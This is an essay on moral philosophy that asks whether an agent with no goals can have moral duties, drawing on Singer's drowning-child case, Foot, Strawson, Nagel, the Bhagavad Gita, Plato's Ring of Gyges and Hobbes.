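# Can an agent without goals have moral duties, and what could justify them without self-interest or fear?

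## The question and the terms it depends on

A central question in moral philosophy is whether everyone has good reason to do what morality requires. Philosophers usually ask it about people with the wrong desires, such as a tyrant or a criminal without a conscience, but it also arises for an agent with no desires at all. Two familiar reasons to be moral, self-interest and fear, do not apply to such an agent, because it gains nothing by acting well and has nothing to fear from acting badly. If it has moral duties, something else must justify them. The question belongs partly to ethics, which studies what agents ought to do, and partly to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

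In the pond case, a child is drowning and an agent that wants nothing is standing at the edge of the pond. The agent can pull the child out without sacrificing anything, and nobody will ever know what it did. Does it have a moral duty to save the child?

The example adapts one from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972), in which he imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Singer held that he ought to wade in, even if his clothes got muddy, because anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He later put the case to his students, adding that the rescue would make them miss their first class, and all of them said they had an obligation to save the child, as he recounts in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997). In ancient China, Mencius had used a similar image to show that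 anyone would feel alarm and compassion at the sight, and not out of self-interest, according to *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015). But Mencius's onlookers, and presumably Singer's students, care whether the child lives. The agent at the pond does not, so the students' answer doesn't settle whether it has the same obligation.

The case also assumes that ordinary people have a duty to rescue when rescue is easy. Some deny this and hold that our only duty is to do no harm. The commentary *Peter Singer Famine Affluence and Morality* rejects that view on the basis of Singer's example. A reader who thinks we only have a duty to do no harm can instead ask whether the agent must refrain from pushing the child in. But this is an easier test than rescue, because an agent that wants nothing has no motive to push anyone and would comply by standing still, which would violate a duty to rescue.

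### Duties, goals and agents

A *duty*, or obligation, is an act that an agent morally must do, so that failing to do it without an excuse is wrong. If a woman promises to collect a friend's daughter from school, she has a duty to be there. A burst tyre would excuse her absence, but wanting to watch television would not. Bringing the girl a cake would be kind, but she has no duty to do it. The *ground* of a duty is the fact that makes it a duty, in this case the promise. Her motive for going may be something else, such as affection for the girl or fear of a phone call from the teacher.

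A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent is disposed to bring about, whether or not it has feelings about it. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot gives the example of a man who wants to be a respectable philosopher. He still wants this on a morning when the thought stirs no feeling in him, and it still gives him something to get out of bed for. An agent without feelings can therefore still have goals. Goals include passing inclinations, long projects and devotion to a family or a country. A *goal-free agent* has no goals of its own before it considers what it ought to do, but it may then come to aim at rescuing a child because it concludes that it ought to.

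*Self-interest* is narrower than having a goal, because it concerns only how well the agent's own life goes. Going to the dentist serves it. A father who sits up all night with a sick child has a goal, but not a self-interested one. Foot makes the same point about charity. A person can want other people's good without also wanting a reputation for kindness or the pleasure of playing the helper. An agent without self-interest might therefore still have generous goals, but the agent at the pond lacks those too. A *sanction* is a penalty an agent faces for breaking a rule, such as a parking fine, a neighbour's coldness or a guilty conscience. Fear of sanctions can influence only an agent that wants to avoid them.

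Being able to have duties is also distinct from being able to benefit from them. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, describes moral agents as accountable for at least some of their conduct, and therefore subject to duties and open to praise and blame. Moral recipients, whom other writers call *moral patients*, are owed consideration for their own sakes. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, since its parents owe it food and warmth but it does them no wrong by crying at night. The child in the pond is plainly a moral patient, but whether the figure at the edge is a moral agent is part of the question. Haksar doubts that anything could be a moral agent without also being a recipient, except in a weak sense of agency that includes robots and corporations. An agent with no goals may have no welfare for others to respect, in which case his doubt applies to it directly.

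### Reasons and imperatives

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and a *motivating reason* is the consideration an agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of introducing it, and a conscientious finance minister may introduce it for that reason. A corrupt minister, who has the same normative reason but doesn't act on it, may introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

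Normative reasons can also compete. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet, and may be the stronger reason. So an agent can have a reason to do something without being required to do it. When philosophers discuss whether morality gives people reasons, they mean normative ones, and "reason" alone has that meaning from here on.

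In Immanuel Kant's terms, a *hypothetical imperative* is a requirement that holds only if the agent has a certain goal. For example, you should warm the jug if you want your coffee hot. A *categorical imperative* holds whatever goals the agent has. Foot tells the two apart by whether we would take our advice back on learning that the agent's goals are not what we assumed. If we advise a traveller to take a certain train because we believe he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But if we also tell him not to steal his neighbour's suitcase, we don't take that back when we learn that he wants the suitcase very much and has no interest in honesty. A goal-free agent has no goals for a hypothetical imperative to depend on, so any duty it has at the pond must be categorical.

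### Applying, giving a reason and moving

When people say that a duty "binds" someone, they may mean that a rule applies to that agent, that it gives the agent a reason to act, or that it moves the agent to act.

Foot uses a club rule to separate the first two. A club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member answers that he is resigning tomorrow and does not care what the club thinks of him. The secretary has no cause to say "sorry, I was mistaken", because the rule still applies to the man while he is a member. But the man may well be right that he has no reason to obey it. Foot says the same of etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense, and they can sensibly ask why they should follow it. In the thin sense that they apply even to people who don't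 care about them, rules of etiquette are as categorical as moral rules. Defenders of morality's special authority also claim that moral rules, unlike club rules, give everyone a reason to obey them.

Having a reason to act is also different from being moved to act. A woman asleep in a burning house has an excellent reason to leave, but it does not move her. People can be moved, too, by something that is not a reason. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity moves him, but it never happened, so it cannot count in favour of anything, and even real infidelity would hardly justify murder.

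Duty, reason and motivation go together in most people's lives, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation (2006) notes that our moral judgments typically move us at least a little, even though we do not always act on them. A decent passer-by who sees the child recognises a duty, takes the danger as a reason and wades in without distinguishing the three. For the agent at the pond, we have to ask separately whether the duty to rescue applies to it, whether the child's danger is a reason for it to wade in, and whether anything could move it to do so. If nothing could, that alone would not settle the first two questions.

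### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes from three claims, each of which has something to recommend it:

1. A duty gives its bearer a reason to act.
2. Every reason depends on some goal of the one who has it.
3. An agent without goals can have duties.

Suppose (3) is true and the agent at the pond has a duty to rescue the child. By (1), it has a reason to do so. By (2), that reason depends on one of its goals, but it has none. So the three claims can't all be true, though any two of them can. This holds whether or not a goal-free agent exists, since (1) and (2) are meant to apply to every possible agent.

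Claim (1) is a form of moral rationalism, which Michael Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, defines as the view that moral facts entail facts about reasons for action. Lord and Plunkett (2017), in *Reasons internalism*, distinguish a weak version, on which a moral reason to do something is always also a normative reason to do it, from a strong one, on which a decisive moral reason is always a decisive normative reason. The puzzle needs only the weak kind of link, because if (2) is true, even an easily outweighed reason would have to depend on a goal.

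An example that Lord and Plunkett take from the philosopher Mark Schroeder shows why (2) is appealing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, and both are invited to a party where there will be dancing. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. If some reasons depend on what a person wants, perhaps all do. But when someone is in need and helping is easy, there seems to be a reason to help whatever the helper happens to want.

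The goal in claim (2) has to be one that the agent has independently of the duty. Otherwise the agent could decide that it ought to rescue the child, acquire the goal of rescuing the child, and then cite that goal as the source of the reason it needed to make that decision. Some philosophers prefer a softer version of (2), on which reasons depend on what an agent would want if it were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among its desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) reports that Smith is optimistic that all agents would then converge on the same desires, while Richard Joyce replies that their final desires would depend on their initial ones. The agent at the pond is a difficult case for Smith because it has no desires to reconcile.

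The same encyclopedia entry describes a similar puzzle, which replaces (3) with the claim that some acts are wrong for any agent, whatever it desires. Its example is Hitler's order of genocide, which was wrong even if it served his desires and frustrated none of them. Claim (3) goes further because it concerns an agent with no desires, rather than one with terrible desires. Someone could accept that Hitler's order was wrong whatever he desired and still doubt that the agent at the pond has duties.

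Brink (1992), in *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*, builds the puzzle from four claims: moral requirements apply to agents independently of their aims or interests; these requirements provide reasons; reasons depend on the agent's aims or interests; and there is no necessary connection between acting for others and any aim or interest of the agent. Brink needs the fourth claim because the agents in the puzzle have aims, and acting morally might always turn out to serve one of them. Tilley (2004), in *Desires, Reasons, and Reasons to be Moral*, examines the argument that even a sociopath wants to avoid punishment, and that living morally is one of the best ways to avoid it. Tilley answers that a clever enough wrongdoer may do just as well by hiding his crimes, and that a desire need not supply a reason for every act that would satisfy it. An agent without goals has no desire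 for morality to serve, so this argument doesn't apply and the first three claims are enough here.

Something has to go, and each choice has a price.

- To deny (1) is to accept that the agent could do wrong by leaving the child in the water and yet have had no reason to do anything else. Foot took this way out in 1972.
- To deny (2) is to hold that the child's danger counts in favour of action even for an agent that cares about nothing, and to take on the task of explaining how it can. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends a position of this kind, following John McDowell's reply to Foot.
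- To deny (3) is to say that the agent does no wrong if it watches the child drown. One can say this about goal-free agents alone, or as part of a more general view: that duties vary with the characteristics of the agents who have them, as Gilbert Harman argued, or that moral claims are all false, as J. L. Mackie did.

The first question is what exactly the agent lacks and whether it can still act, because a thing that cannot act has no duty to rescue anyone, and (3) would then fail regardless of any reasons for the duty. Reward, fear and bargaining come next because they are the most familiar grounds for duty, and until they are set aside it is hard to tell whether some nobler ground also supports the duty. Once they are set aside, the conflict between (1) and (2) is clear, and one can ask whether a duty must be based on a desire.

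If it does not, it must rest on something else. The natural first candidate is the agent's own rational agency, which is where Kant looked. If merely being an agent brought duties with it, the agent at the pond would already have everything required. If that fails, the ground may lie in the people whom the duty protects, or in principles that the agent could accept from a standpoint that gives no special weight to its own position. Responsibility comes after these questions, because nobody can tell whether an agent deserves blame for breaking a duty without knowing whether it had one. But the answer about responsibility may mean revisiting the earlier questions. On Haksar's definition, moral agents are accountable for at least some of what they do, so if nobody could ever hold the agent at the pond responsible for anything, it would be doubtful whether it ever had a duty to rescue.

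## Settle what the agent lacks, and whether it can still act

The phrase "agent that wants nothing" could describe several quite different kinds of agent, and whether the pond case tests anything depends on which kind is in it. At least one kind could not rescue the child, whatever it thought about her.

### Four kinds of agent

The *selfless agent* has no interest in how its own life goes but may have other goals. Imagine a widower who no longer cares whether he eats but drives across town every Sunday to mow his daughter's lawn. He could face the pond case, but it is a weak test because he may well want the child to live. If he does, even someone who thinks all reasons depend on goals can say he has a reason to wade in.

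The *unfeeling agent* has no felt wants, so it never craves anything and is never pleased or disappointed by what happens. It may still have goals, as Foot's would-be philosopher does on mornings when he feels no enthusiasm for his ambition. Some of those goals may even concern itself, because a creature could guard its food without enjoying it. The pond case can arise for an unfeeling agent too, but its position depends on its goals. If it is disposed to keep children alive, it is in the same position as the widower, but if it is disposed only to gather firewood, it resembles the familiar person with the wrong desires.

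The *goal-free agent* defined earlier starts with no goals but may acquire one. Once it is wading in to save the child, it has a goal, so it will reach for her again if she slips from its grasp. This agent brings the three claims into conflict. The pond case can arise for it only if concluding that it ought to save the child can move it to act.

The *permanently goal-free agent* cannot acquire a goal. It may notice the child and even conclude that it ought to help, but it never becomes disposed to bring anything about. To rescue the child is to try to get her out of danger, and trying to do that involves having a goal. Kant held that every action has an end. The agent might fall into the pond and happen to push the child towards the bank, but that would be an accident. If duties extend only to what an agent can do, this agent has no duty to rescue her. An agent that could form the goal but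 never does is different. It is a goal-free agent that stood still, and the question in the pond case is whether it did wrong.

### Wanting without acting, and acting without feeling

These agents are easy to confuse because wanting, acting and feeling usually occur together in human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, dislike being without it and keep thinking about it. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines two races of creatures in whom wanting, acting and feeling do not all occur together.

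The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) uses his own words to describe his Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the surface of a planet. They take a profound interest in the local weather, and they have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires. But they lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour, and they are not even disposed to behave. One of them might long for rain all week and be delighted when it came, without showing either feeling.

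If such creatures are possible, the most widely held theory of desire is wrong to treat wanting something as simply a disposition to bring it about. In the version Smith defends, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A Weather Watcher at the edge of the pond might want the child to live more than anything, but it would still be permanently goal-free because it is not disposed to bring anything about. So an agent without goals may still care what happens, and we can't tell from its inaction whether it does.

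Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires, because nobody desires something while thinking that nothing she could do would help bring it about. But this condition concerns what the creature thinks, so a Weather Watcher that believed it could bring on rain by concentrating hard would meet it and still be unable to act.

Döring and Eker also hold that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* objects that desires would then vanish and reappear in a peculiar way. If a woman who wants God to exist came to believe that he does, and later lost her faith, her desire would vanish when she started believing and return when she stopped. It seems more sensible to say that she had it throughout, just as a magnetic field is still there when someone breaks the compass. The post nevertheless concludes that we would have no reason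 to credit real Weather Watchers with desires, since we use desires to explain what people do. That may be right, but it concerns only our evidence, and creatures can have desires that nobody has any reason to ascribe to them.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, gives a less exotic example. A man's friend has written a paper arguing that some strange stuff on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the stuff to be water, though he has no particular interest in the planet. He can do nothing to make it water, and this doesn't frustrate him. His concern for his friend is serious, even if someone might call his desire a mere wish.

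Some human beings may resemble the Weather Watchers, because neurological injuries can remove a person's dispositions to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in setting out Strawson's view. But it would be hard to tell whether such a patient had no goals. Suppose that a woman with a brain injury sits in her chair all day and does nothing on her own initiative, but lays the table when her son asks her to. She might be acting only on the thought that she ought to. Or the request might have revived an old goal, such as pleasing her son, which her injury had kept her from pursuing unprompted. If she did the same for a stranger, she might simply want to be polite. Her case could show that someone who never acts unprompted can still be able to act, but not that she has no goals.

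Strawson's other race, the Aldebaranians, have beliefs and sensations but cannot feel any emotion, pleasure or displeasure. But they enter what he calls "M states", which combine with their beliefs to make them move about in ways that look purposeful. An Aldebaranian in the right M state who believes there is firewood behind the hill will walk over the hill. The blog post *Galen got there first* (2005), which quotes the passage, explains that Strawson thinks desire requires a connection with feeling, although he admits that some people would say the Aldebaranians have desires.

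We need not settle whether Aldebaranians do, because they certainly have goals. An Aldebaranian at the pond feels nothing, but if its M states dispose it to preserve life, it will reliably rescue the child. This is one way a goal can enter the case unnoticed. When someone describes a creature as cold and emotionless, the reader assumes it wants nothing, so when it helps the child, it appears to have acted on duty alone.

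Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson should have gone further. He agrees that wanting is not a disposition to act, but he sees no better case for tying it to pleasure. People want unpleasant things as a means to something else, such as cold showers for their health, and they want their children to do well after their own deaths, when they can't enjoy it. So he invents the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They could still set standards for the weather and note whether it met them. For Roughley, that is the core of wanting, an attitude one could express by saying "let it be the case that it rains".

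On this view, the agent at the pond would come to want the child saved by accepting that the child is to be saved, without feeling any warmth towards her. Roughley gives the example of office cleaners who, when someone rudely asks what they want, answer that they want to empty the bin. They are following a standard they accepted when they took the job, not looking forward to the task. But people usually take cleaning jobs because they want the wages, so they accept the standard in order to meet an ordinary goal. The agent at the pond has no such goal, and we still need to show that anything could lead it to accept a standard, or to act on one.

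### Why it might never move

On the *belief-desire account* of action, an agent without desires could not act. A man takes his umbrella because he wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep him dry. If he didn't mind getting wet, or thought the umbrella was full of holes, he would leave it in the stand. The account goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions". Hull (2023) writes in *The Detoxification of Desire* that desires provide the ends and beliefs only the means.

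The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the account its best-known modern form in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He argued that the pair of attitudes explains the act by causing it. He used the term "pro attitudes" instead of "desires", and included moral views among them along with urges and cravings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories like this are possibly the most widely accepted accounts of intentional action.

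The agent at the pond believes that the child is drowning, that the water is shallow and that wading in would save her. Without a desire, these beliefs do not move it to act. If it also comes to believe that it ought to save her, this fourth belief does not move it either, because it has no desire to do what it ought to do.

This argument conflates two claims. The first is that every action needs a desire. The second is that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an older one, as when a man who wants to stay dry works out that he wants his umbrella. The first claim is enough to show that a permanently goal-free agent never acts. But it doesn't rule out a goal-free agent acquiring a desire on seeing the child and acting on it. To show that the agent would stay on the bank, a follower of Hume needs the second claim as well.

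Critics doubt that anyone has properly established either claim. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) describe the idea that desires are essentially motivating states as a dogma, which philosophers often take for granted and rarely defend in detail. In *How moral knowledge motivates*, Proctor (2010) argues that Hume did not establish the theory named after him, and that there is no good argument for it. But a poorly defended theory may still be true, and the umbrella example is hard to dismiss. We still need an account of how a goal-free agent could form a first desire.

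### How a reason could produce a desire

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel offers one. He distinguishes *unmotivated desires*, such as hunger, which come over us, from *motivated desires*, which we arrive at by deliberating. He accepts that whenever people act, they have a desire to do what they're doing, but he denies that there must always be an unmotivated desire behind it.

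Foot, who endorsed Nagel's argument, gives the example of a man who is not hungry now but goes shopping because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. It would be odd to deny that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow. Nagel thinks that anyone who intentionally pursues something thereby counts as wanting it. The man's desire is then a logical consequence of his acting for that reason, rather than something we have found in him that drove him to the shops. Whatever explains why he went also explains why he has the desire, and that may be nothing more than his realising that the cupboard will be empty.

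The same could be true at the pond. The agent sees the child, takes her danger as a reason to help, and wades in. We can say that it wants to save her, but it has this desire because it recognised a reason, and it needed no earlier desire to do so. Nagel's point is only that taking the danger as a reason might be enough to make the agent act. Whether the danger really is a reason for an agent of this kind is a separate question.

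Pigden argues in *A Niggle at Nagel* that the passage has misled a generation of philosophers and doesn't prove what they think it does. Nagel concludes that because a desire follows logically from a description of what someone did, the desire need not have helped to cause the action. But it also follows logically from the fact that John is a son that he has, or has had, parents, and they still helped to produce him. Similarly, the shopper's acting for the sake of tomorrow's dinner may logically imply that he wants to eat tomorrow, but that desire may still have caused him to go shopping.

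This seems right, and it means Nagel has not shown that people ever act without a prior desire. Pigden also considers a more modest reading, on which Nagel was only trying to show that our concepts don't rule this out. He replies that this would not be enough for Nagel, who wanted to prove that altruism is a rational requirement for actual human beings. Actual human beings may be unable to act in a way that our concepts allow, just as pigs can't fly even though the concept of a pig doesn't rule it out.

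The pond case needs much less than Nagel did. The three claims are about any possible agent, so it does not matter whether human beings ever start from nothing. Pigden thinks the modest conclusion is probably true, though not for Nagel's reasons. In his view, someone could do one thing because it would lead to a second without already wanting the second, though he adds that this would be psychologically weird and perhaps deeply irrational. Anyone who insists that no mind could work like that would need an argument about minds, because the claim does not follow from what we mean by "want".

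### Does the agent want to do its duty?

A follower of Hume is likely to say that the agent must have wanted to do its duty all along, because otherwise concluding that it ought to save the child would not have moved it to act. If so, the agent always had one very general goal, and saving the child was a way to pursue it. The reply is tempting because "it wants to do its duty" sounds true of almost any agent that does its duty.

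The sentence can be understood in two ways. It might give new information about the agent, as when we learn that the neighbour who returned our wallet wants to be elected mayor. That claim could be false, and if we believe it, we expect other things of him, such as campaigning. Or the sentence might only redescribe what the agent did. If the neighbour returned the wallet because it was ours, saying that he "wanted to return it" adds nothing to what we know about him.

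Pigden's account of desire suggests a way to tell which it is. He thinks that someone who wants an outcome is disposed to do many different things to get it, and to remove whatever stands in the way. A man who wants to whistle while he works will take out his chewing gum. So if the agent had a standing goal of doing its duty, we should expect to see signs of it before the child fell in. It might have learned to swim in case anyone needed rescuing, or refused to make promises so that it could never break one. If it did nothing like this and only waded in when it saw the child, then saying it had the goal seems to be just another way of describing what it did.

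Preparations would not prove that an agent had the goal of doing its duty, although a complete lack of them would be evidence that it lacked that goal. An agent might have learned to swim because it concluded, on that occasion too, that it ought to.

A follower of Hume could argue that the agent already had a goal before the child fell in, because it would have rescued someone if it judged that it ought to, and this amounts to a disposition to rescue people. Milligan, defending Strawson, gives a good reason to reject this. By the same reasoning, Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, since he would presumably have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and the conditions were right. In fact, Gandhi would have had to change before he had any such disposition. Likewise, the agent at the pond was at most disposed to become disposed to rescue someone. Some of Strawson's commentators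 think this distinction is a quibble, but Milligan points out that it is the difference between a wicked person and a corruptible one.

Still, the agent has some stable feature that makes it act on its judgments about duty, and another agent might lack it. Some writers describe psychopaths as people who know what is right and don't care. Hull recommends, more or less, that we call this feature a desire. Physicists count anything that changes an object's motion as a force, and he thinks we should likewise count anything that motivates an agent as a desire. This is a reasonable way to use the word. But then "every action comes from a desire" is true by definition, and we can't infer from it what the agent was disposed to bring about beforehand.

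Someone who believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man can conclude that Socrates is mortal without a further desire to be logical. She does need to be able to reason, and some people are better at it than others. The agent's readiness to act on its judgments could be an ability of this kind, though the comparison does not prove that it is.

On some theories of desire, the dispute hardly arises. One theory holds that to desire something is to believe that it is good, and T. M. Scanlon holds that the desires that move us are judgments about what we have reason to do. The agent would then acquire a desire to save the child by concluding that it had reason to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that tie desire to the good face a difficulty because rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to think of anything as good.

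A harder problem is how the agent comes to think about its duty at all. If it deliberates in order to find out what it ought to do, it already has a goal. Curiosity, a wish to be consistent and a wish to finish a train of thought are goals too. The answer would therefore have to come to a goal-free agent without its looking for it, much as we hear a scream without having listened for one. That seems possible, at least when a child is drowning in front of the agent. It is harder to imagine for duties that take long reflection to discover, though one thought might lead to the next without the agent's aiming at a conclusion.

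### Acting without desire in the Bhagavad Gita

Indian philosophy has long debated whether anyone can act without desire. The debate centres on the Bhagavad Gita, part of the Hindu epic the Mahābhārata. The warrior Arjuna is about to fight his own relatives and loses heart. His charioteer, the god Krishna, urges him to do his duty and fight. Krishna tells him that he has a claim only to the action and never to its fruit (verse quoted in translation in *The Ethical Dilemma in the Bhagavadgita*, Lehtonen, 2025). This ideal is usually called *niṣkāma karma*, or action without desire.

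Krishna adds that Arjuna should not become attached to inaction either. For Krishna, being indifferent to an action's results is no excuse for leaving it undone. This matters at the pond, where an agent indifferent to results might seem to have no more reason to wade in than to stand still.

Most modern readers think Krishna means to rule out only selfish desires. They can point to a later verse in which the wise act without attachment, "desiring to accomplish the world's welfare". On this reading, his ideal agent is selfless but still has a goal, the welfare of the world. Lehtonen once held a similar view but now doubts it. Arjuna was horrified by the harm the battle would do, so he was never torn between his own good and the common good. And Krishna later reveals that the warriors will die whether Arjuna fights or not. Lehtonen concludes that acting without desire means not regarding the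 results of one's actions as something one owns or deserves.

Christopher Framarin argues that Krishna literally means Arjuna should act without any desire at all. His *The Desire You Are Required to Get Rid of* (2006) answers the objection that nobody can do this by arguing that action requires a goal but not a desire, and that the Indian tradition as a whole accepts this. An archer, for instance, might aim at a target without longing to hit it. The dissertation *Freedom and desire in the Bhagavad Gītā* also argues that the Gita does not treat desire as necessary for action.

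Lehtonen objects that people who followed Framarin's version of the advice would have to act like automata, without wanting or waiting for anything, whereas following advice seems to require deliberating and deciding. But the archer can choose his target, allow for the wind and decide when to shoot without longing for anything. The objection would be much stronger against an agent that lacked goals as well as longing, but Framarin does not defend such an agent.

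Part of the disagreement may come from translation. Lehtonen notes that the Sanskrit *kāma* is narrower than the English "desire", and that classical authors would not generally have applied it to the desire for liberation from the cycle of rebirth. An agent free of *kāma* could therefore still strongly want liberation. The Gita repeatedly recommends liberation as the final goal of life, and Krishna promises it to those who act without attachment. If Arjuna fights in order to be liberated, he has a goal, and his duty comes with a reward.

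## Remove reward, fear and bargaining, and see which duties remain

People who ask why they should be honest are usually told that honesty pays, that cheats get caught, or that everyone is better off when everyone keeps the rules. Each answer appeals to something the listener wants, so none can justify a duty for the agent at the pond, which wants nothing. But the answers fail in different ways, and some of the philosophers who gave them also believed in other kinds of duty.

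### The Ring of Gyges

In *Republic Book 2* (1969 translation), Plato's brother Glaucon argues that people act justly only because they have to. He does not believe this himself, but he wants to hear Socrates refute it. In this theory, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrongs without being able to take revenge. People who cannot do the first or avoid the second agree not to wrong each other, and they call this agreement justice. Glaucon adds that anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to make such an agreement.

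Glaucon supports the theory with a story about a shepherd in Lydia, whom later writers call Gyges. The shepherd takes a gold ring from a corpse in a chasm opened by an earthquake, and discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He argues that both men would behave in the same way, because nobody would be strong-willed enough to leave other people's goods alone if he could safely take what he liked from the market. He concludes that constraint must have kept the just man honest before.

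This argument assumes that every creature naturally pursues its own advantage, so that removing the penalty leaves nothing to restrain temptation. But if the agent at the pond found the ring, it might vanish and reappear and do nothing else, because it doesn't want the queen, the throne or the apples on the market stall. Glaucon would have to admit that the agent leaves other people's goods alone without being forced to, but he would not have to call it just, since a lamp-post also leaves them alone and isn't just.

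Glaucon also worries that a just man's good name will bring him gifts and honours, so nobody can tell whether he is just for the sake of justice. He therefore gives his perfectly just man a reputation for the worst injustice, and imagines him being whipped, racked and finally crucified. The perfectly unjust man has a spotless reputation and gets high office and his choice of wife. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that fathers who tell their sons to be just praise only the rewards of a good name, and that people think they can buy off the gods with sacrifices.

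The man on the rack is closer to the agent at the pond than the shepherd is, since nobody rewards him for acting well. But the brothers want to know whether he is happier than the unjust man, and Socrates accepts the question. He ranks justice among the things that anyone who is to be happy must love both for themselves and for their results, and argues that a just man is better off because his soul is in good order. Socrates may be right, in which case the shepherd made a bad bargain. But if an agent doesn't care how its own life goes, learning that justice would make it happy gives it no reason to be just.

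### What a penalty can do

We can state Glaucon's point about constraint as a condition. An agent that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep a rule when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a thief would gain 100 by stealing but has a 0.2 chance of being caught and paying a penalty of 600. The expected penalty is 120, which is more than the gain, so he doesn't steal. The ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, reduces the chance of being caught to 0 without changing the gain. For a goal-free agent, nothing counts as a gain or a penalty.

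| Agent | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thief | 100 | 0.2 | 600 | 120 |
| Thief with the ring | 100 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Goal-free agent | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the condition holds only because it counts a tie, 0 against 0, as compliance, so it doesn't show that the goal-free agent obeys every rule. Counting ties this way does no harm with ordinary people, who rarely face exact ties, but for a goal-free agent every choice is a tie. Raising the fine to six million would not break the tie, because the agent would not mind paying it.

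The goal-free agent seems better than the shepherd when we consider only theft and murder, because the shepherd is tempted by them and the goal-free agent is indifferent. But if a child needs rescuing from a pond, the shepherd is the better person to have there, because he can be paid to help. He will probably wade in for 50 gold coins, whether or not he has the ring, while no offer will move the goal-free agent.

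Zuboff, in *A Justification of Moral Values*, removes the sanctions more thoroughly than Plato did. His Gyges can press a button that will kill a distant stranger and earn him £10. The death will look like an accident, so he need not fear the police, and God has agreed to overlook the killing. If he is worried about his conscience, a hypnotist can make him forget what he did, or convince him that he saved a life and got the £10 as a reward.

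Zuboff often put this case to people applying to study philosophy. Most looked for a reason for Gyges not to press the button, then gave up, still believing there was one. Some of their suggestions reintroduced punishment. Others amounted to repeating that the killing would be wrong, and Zuboff, speaking for Gyges, asked why that should matter to him.

Gyges's complaint about punishments is fair, but his other complaint is less so. He agrees that the stranger's life is worth far more to the stranger than £10 is to Gyges, then asks how this can be of any value to *him*. He assumes that a reason for him to act must come from his own good. The applicants could have answered that the stranger's death was the reason, and that it didn't also have to be bad for Gyges.

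Zuboff argues that Gyges's real desires are the ones he would have if he perfectly understood everything involved, including what the stranger's life is like from the inside. He would then want the stranger to live, so Zuboff concludes that not pressing the button is in Gyges's real self-interest. Perhaps the agent at the pond would also want the child to live if it understood what her life was like for her. But this desire would come from her, and it would be odd to call it the agent's self-interest when the interest is hers.

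### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Other Laws of Nature* (1651), a chapter of his *Leviathan*, gives penalties a larger part in morality. He defines injustice as breaking a covenant, or binding agreement. He thinks nothing is just or unjust until some power can make people keep their covenants by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. He leaves out the chance of being caught. A penalty of 110 is greater than a gain of 100, but it will not stop a thief who expects to be caught only one time in five.

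Hobbes's character the Foole asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would be to their advantage. He agrees that people call this unjust, but he wonders whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when it wins someone a kingdom and lets him ignore what others think of him, as it did for the shepherd.

Hobbes replies that an action likely to ruin you is unreasonable even if you get away with it. Where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them can stay among them only while they misjudge him. He can't reasonably count on their mistakes, and he will die if they throw him out.

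This is quite a good reply to someone who might be found out. The penalty is so terrible that even a small risk of it can outweigh a large gain. If the chance of detection is one in a thousand and the gain is 100, any penalty above 100,000 outweighs the gain, and most of us value our lives at more than that. But the shepherd's chance of detection is zero, so he can count on other people's mistakes. The agent at the pond may be as visible as anyone else, and its neighbours may well drive it away, but it doesn't object to being driven away or even to dying.

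Hobbes says that everyone, by necessity of nature, tries to get what he needs to stay alive, and that every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it, so his theory does not describe an agent without goals. It would also be hard to include such an agent through a covenant, because he holds that covenants of mutual trust are invalid while either side has cause to fear that the other won't perform. He says a government removes this fear by threatening punishment, but a threat would not remove it here, because the agent does not fear punishment. Suppose the child's mother looks after the agent's house in return for its promise to watch her daughter at the pond. If the agent breaks its promise, Hobbes may have to say that there was never a valid covenant to break, though most of us would think the mother had a legitimate complaint.

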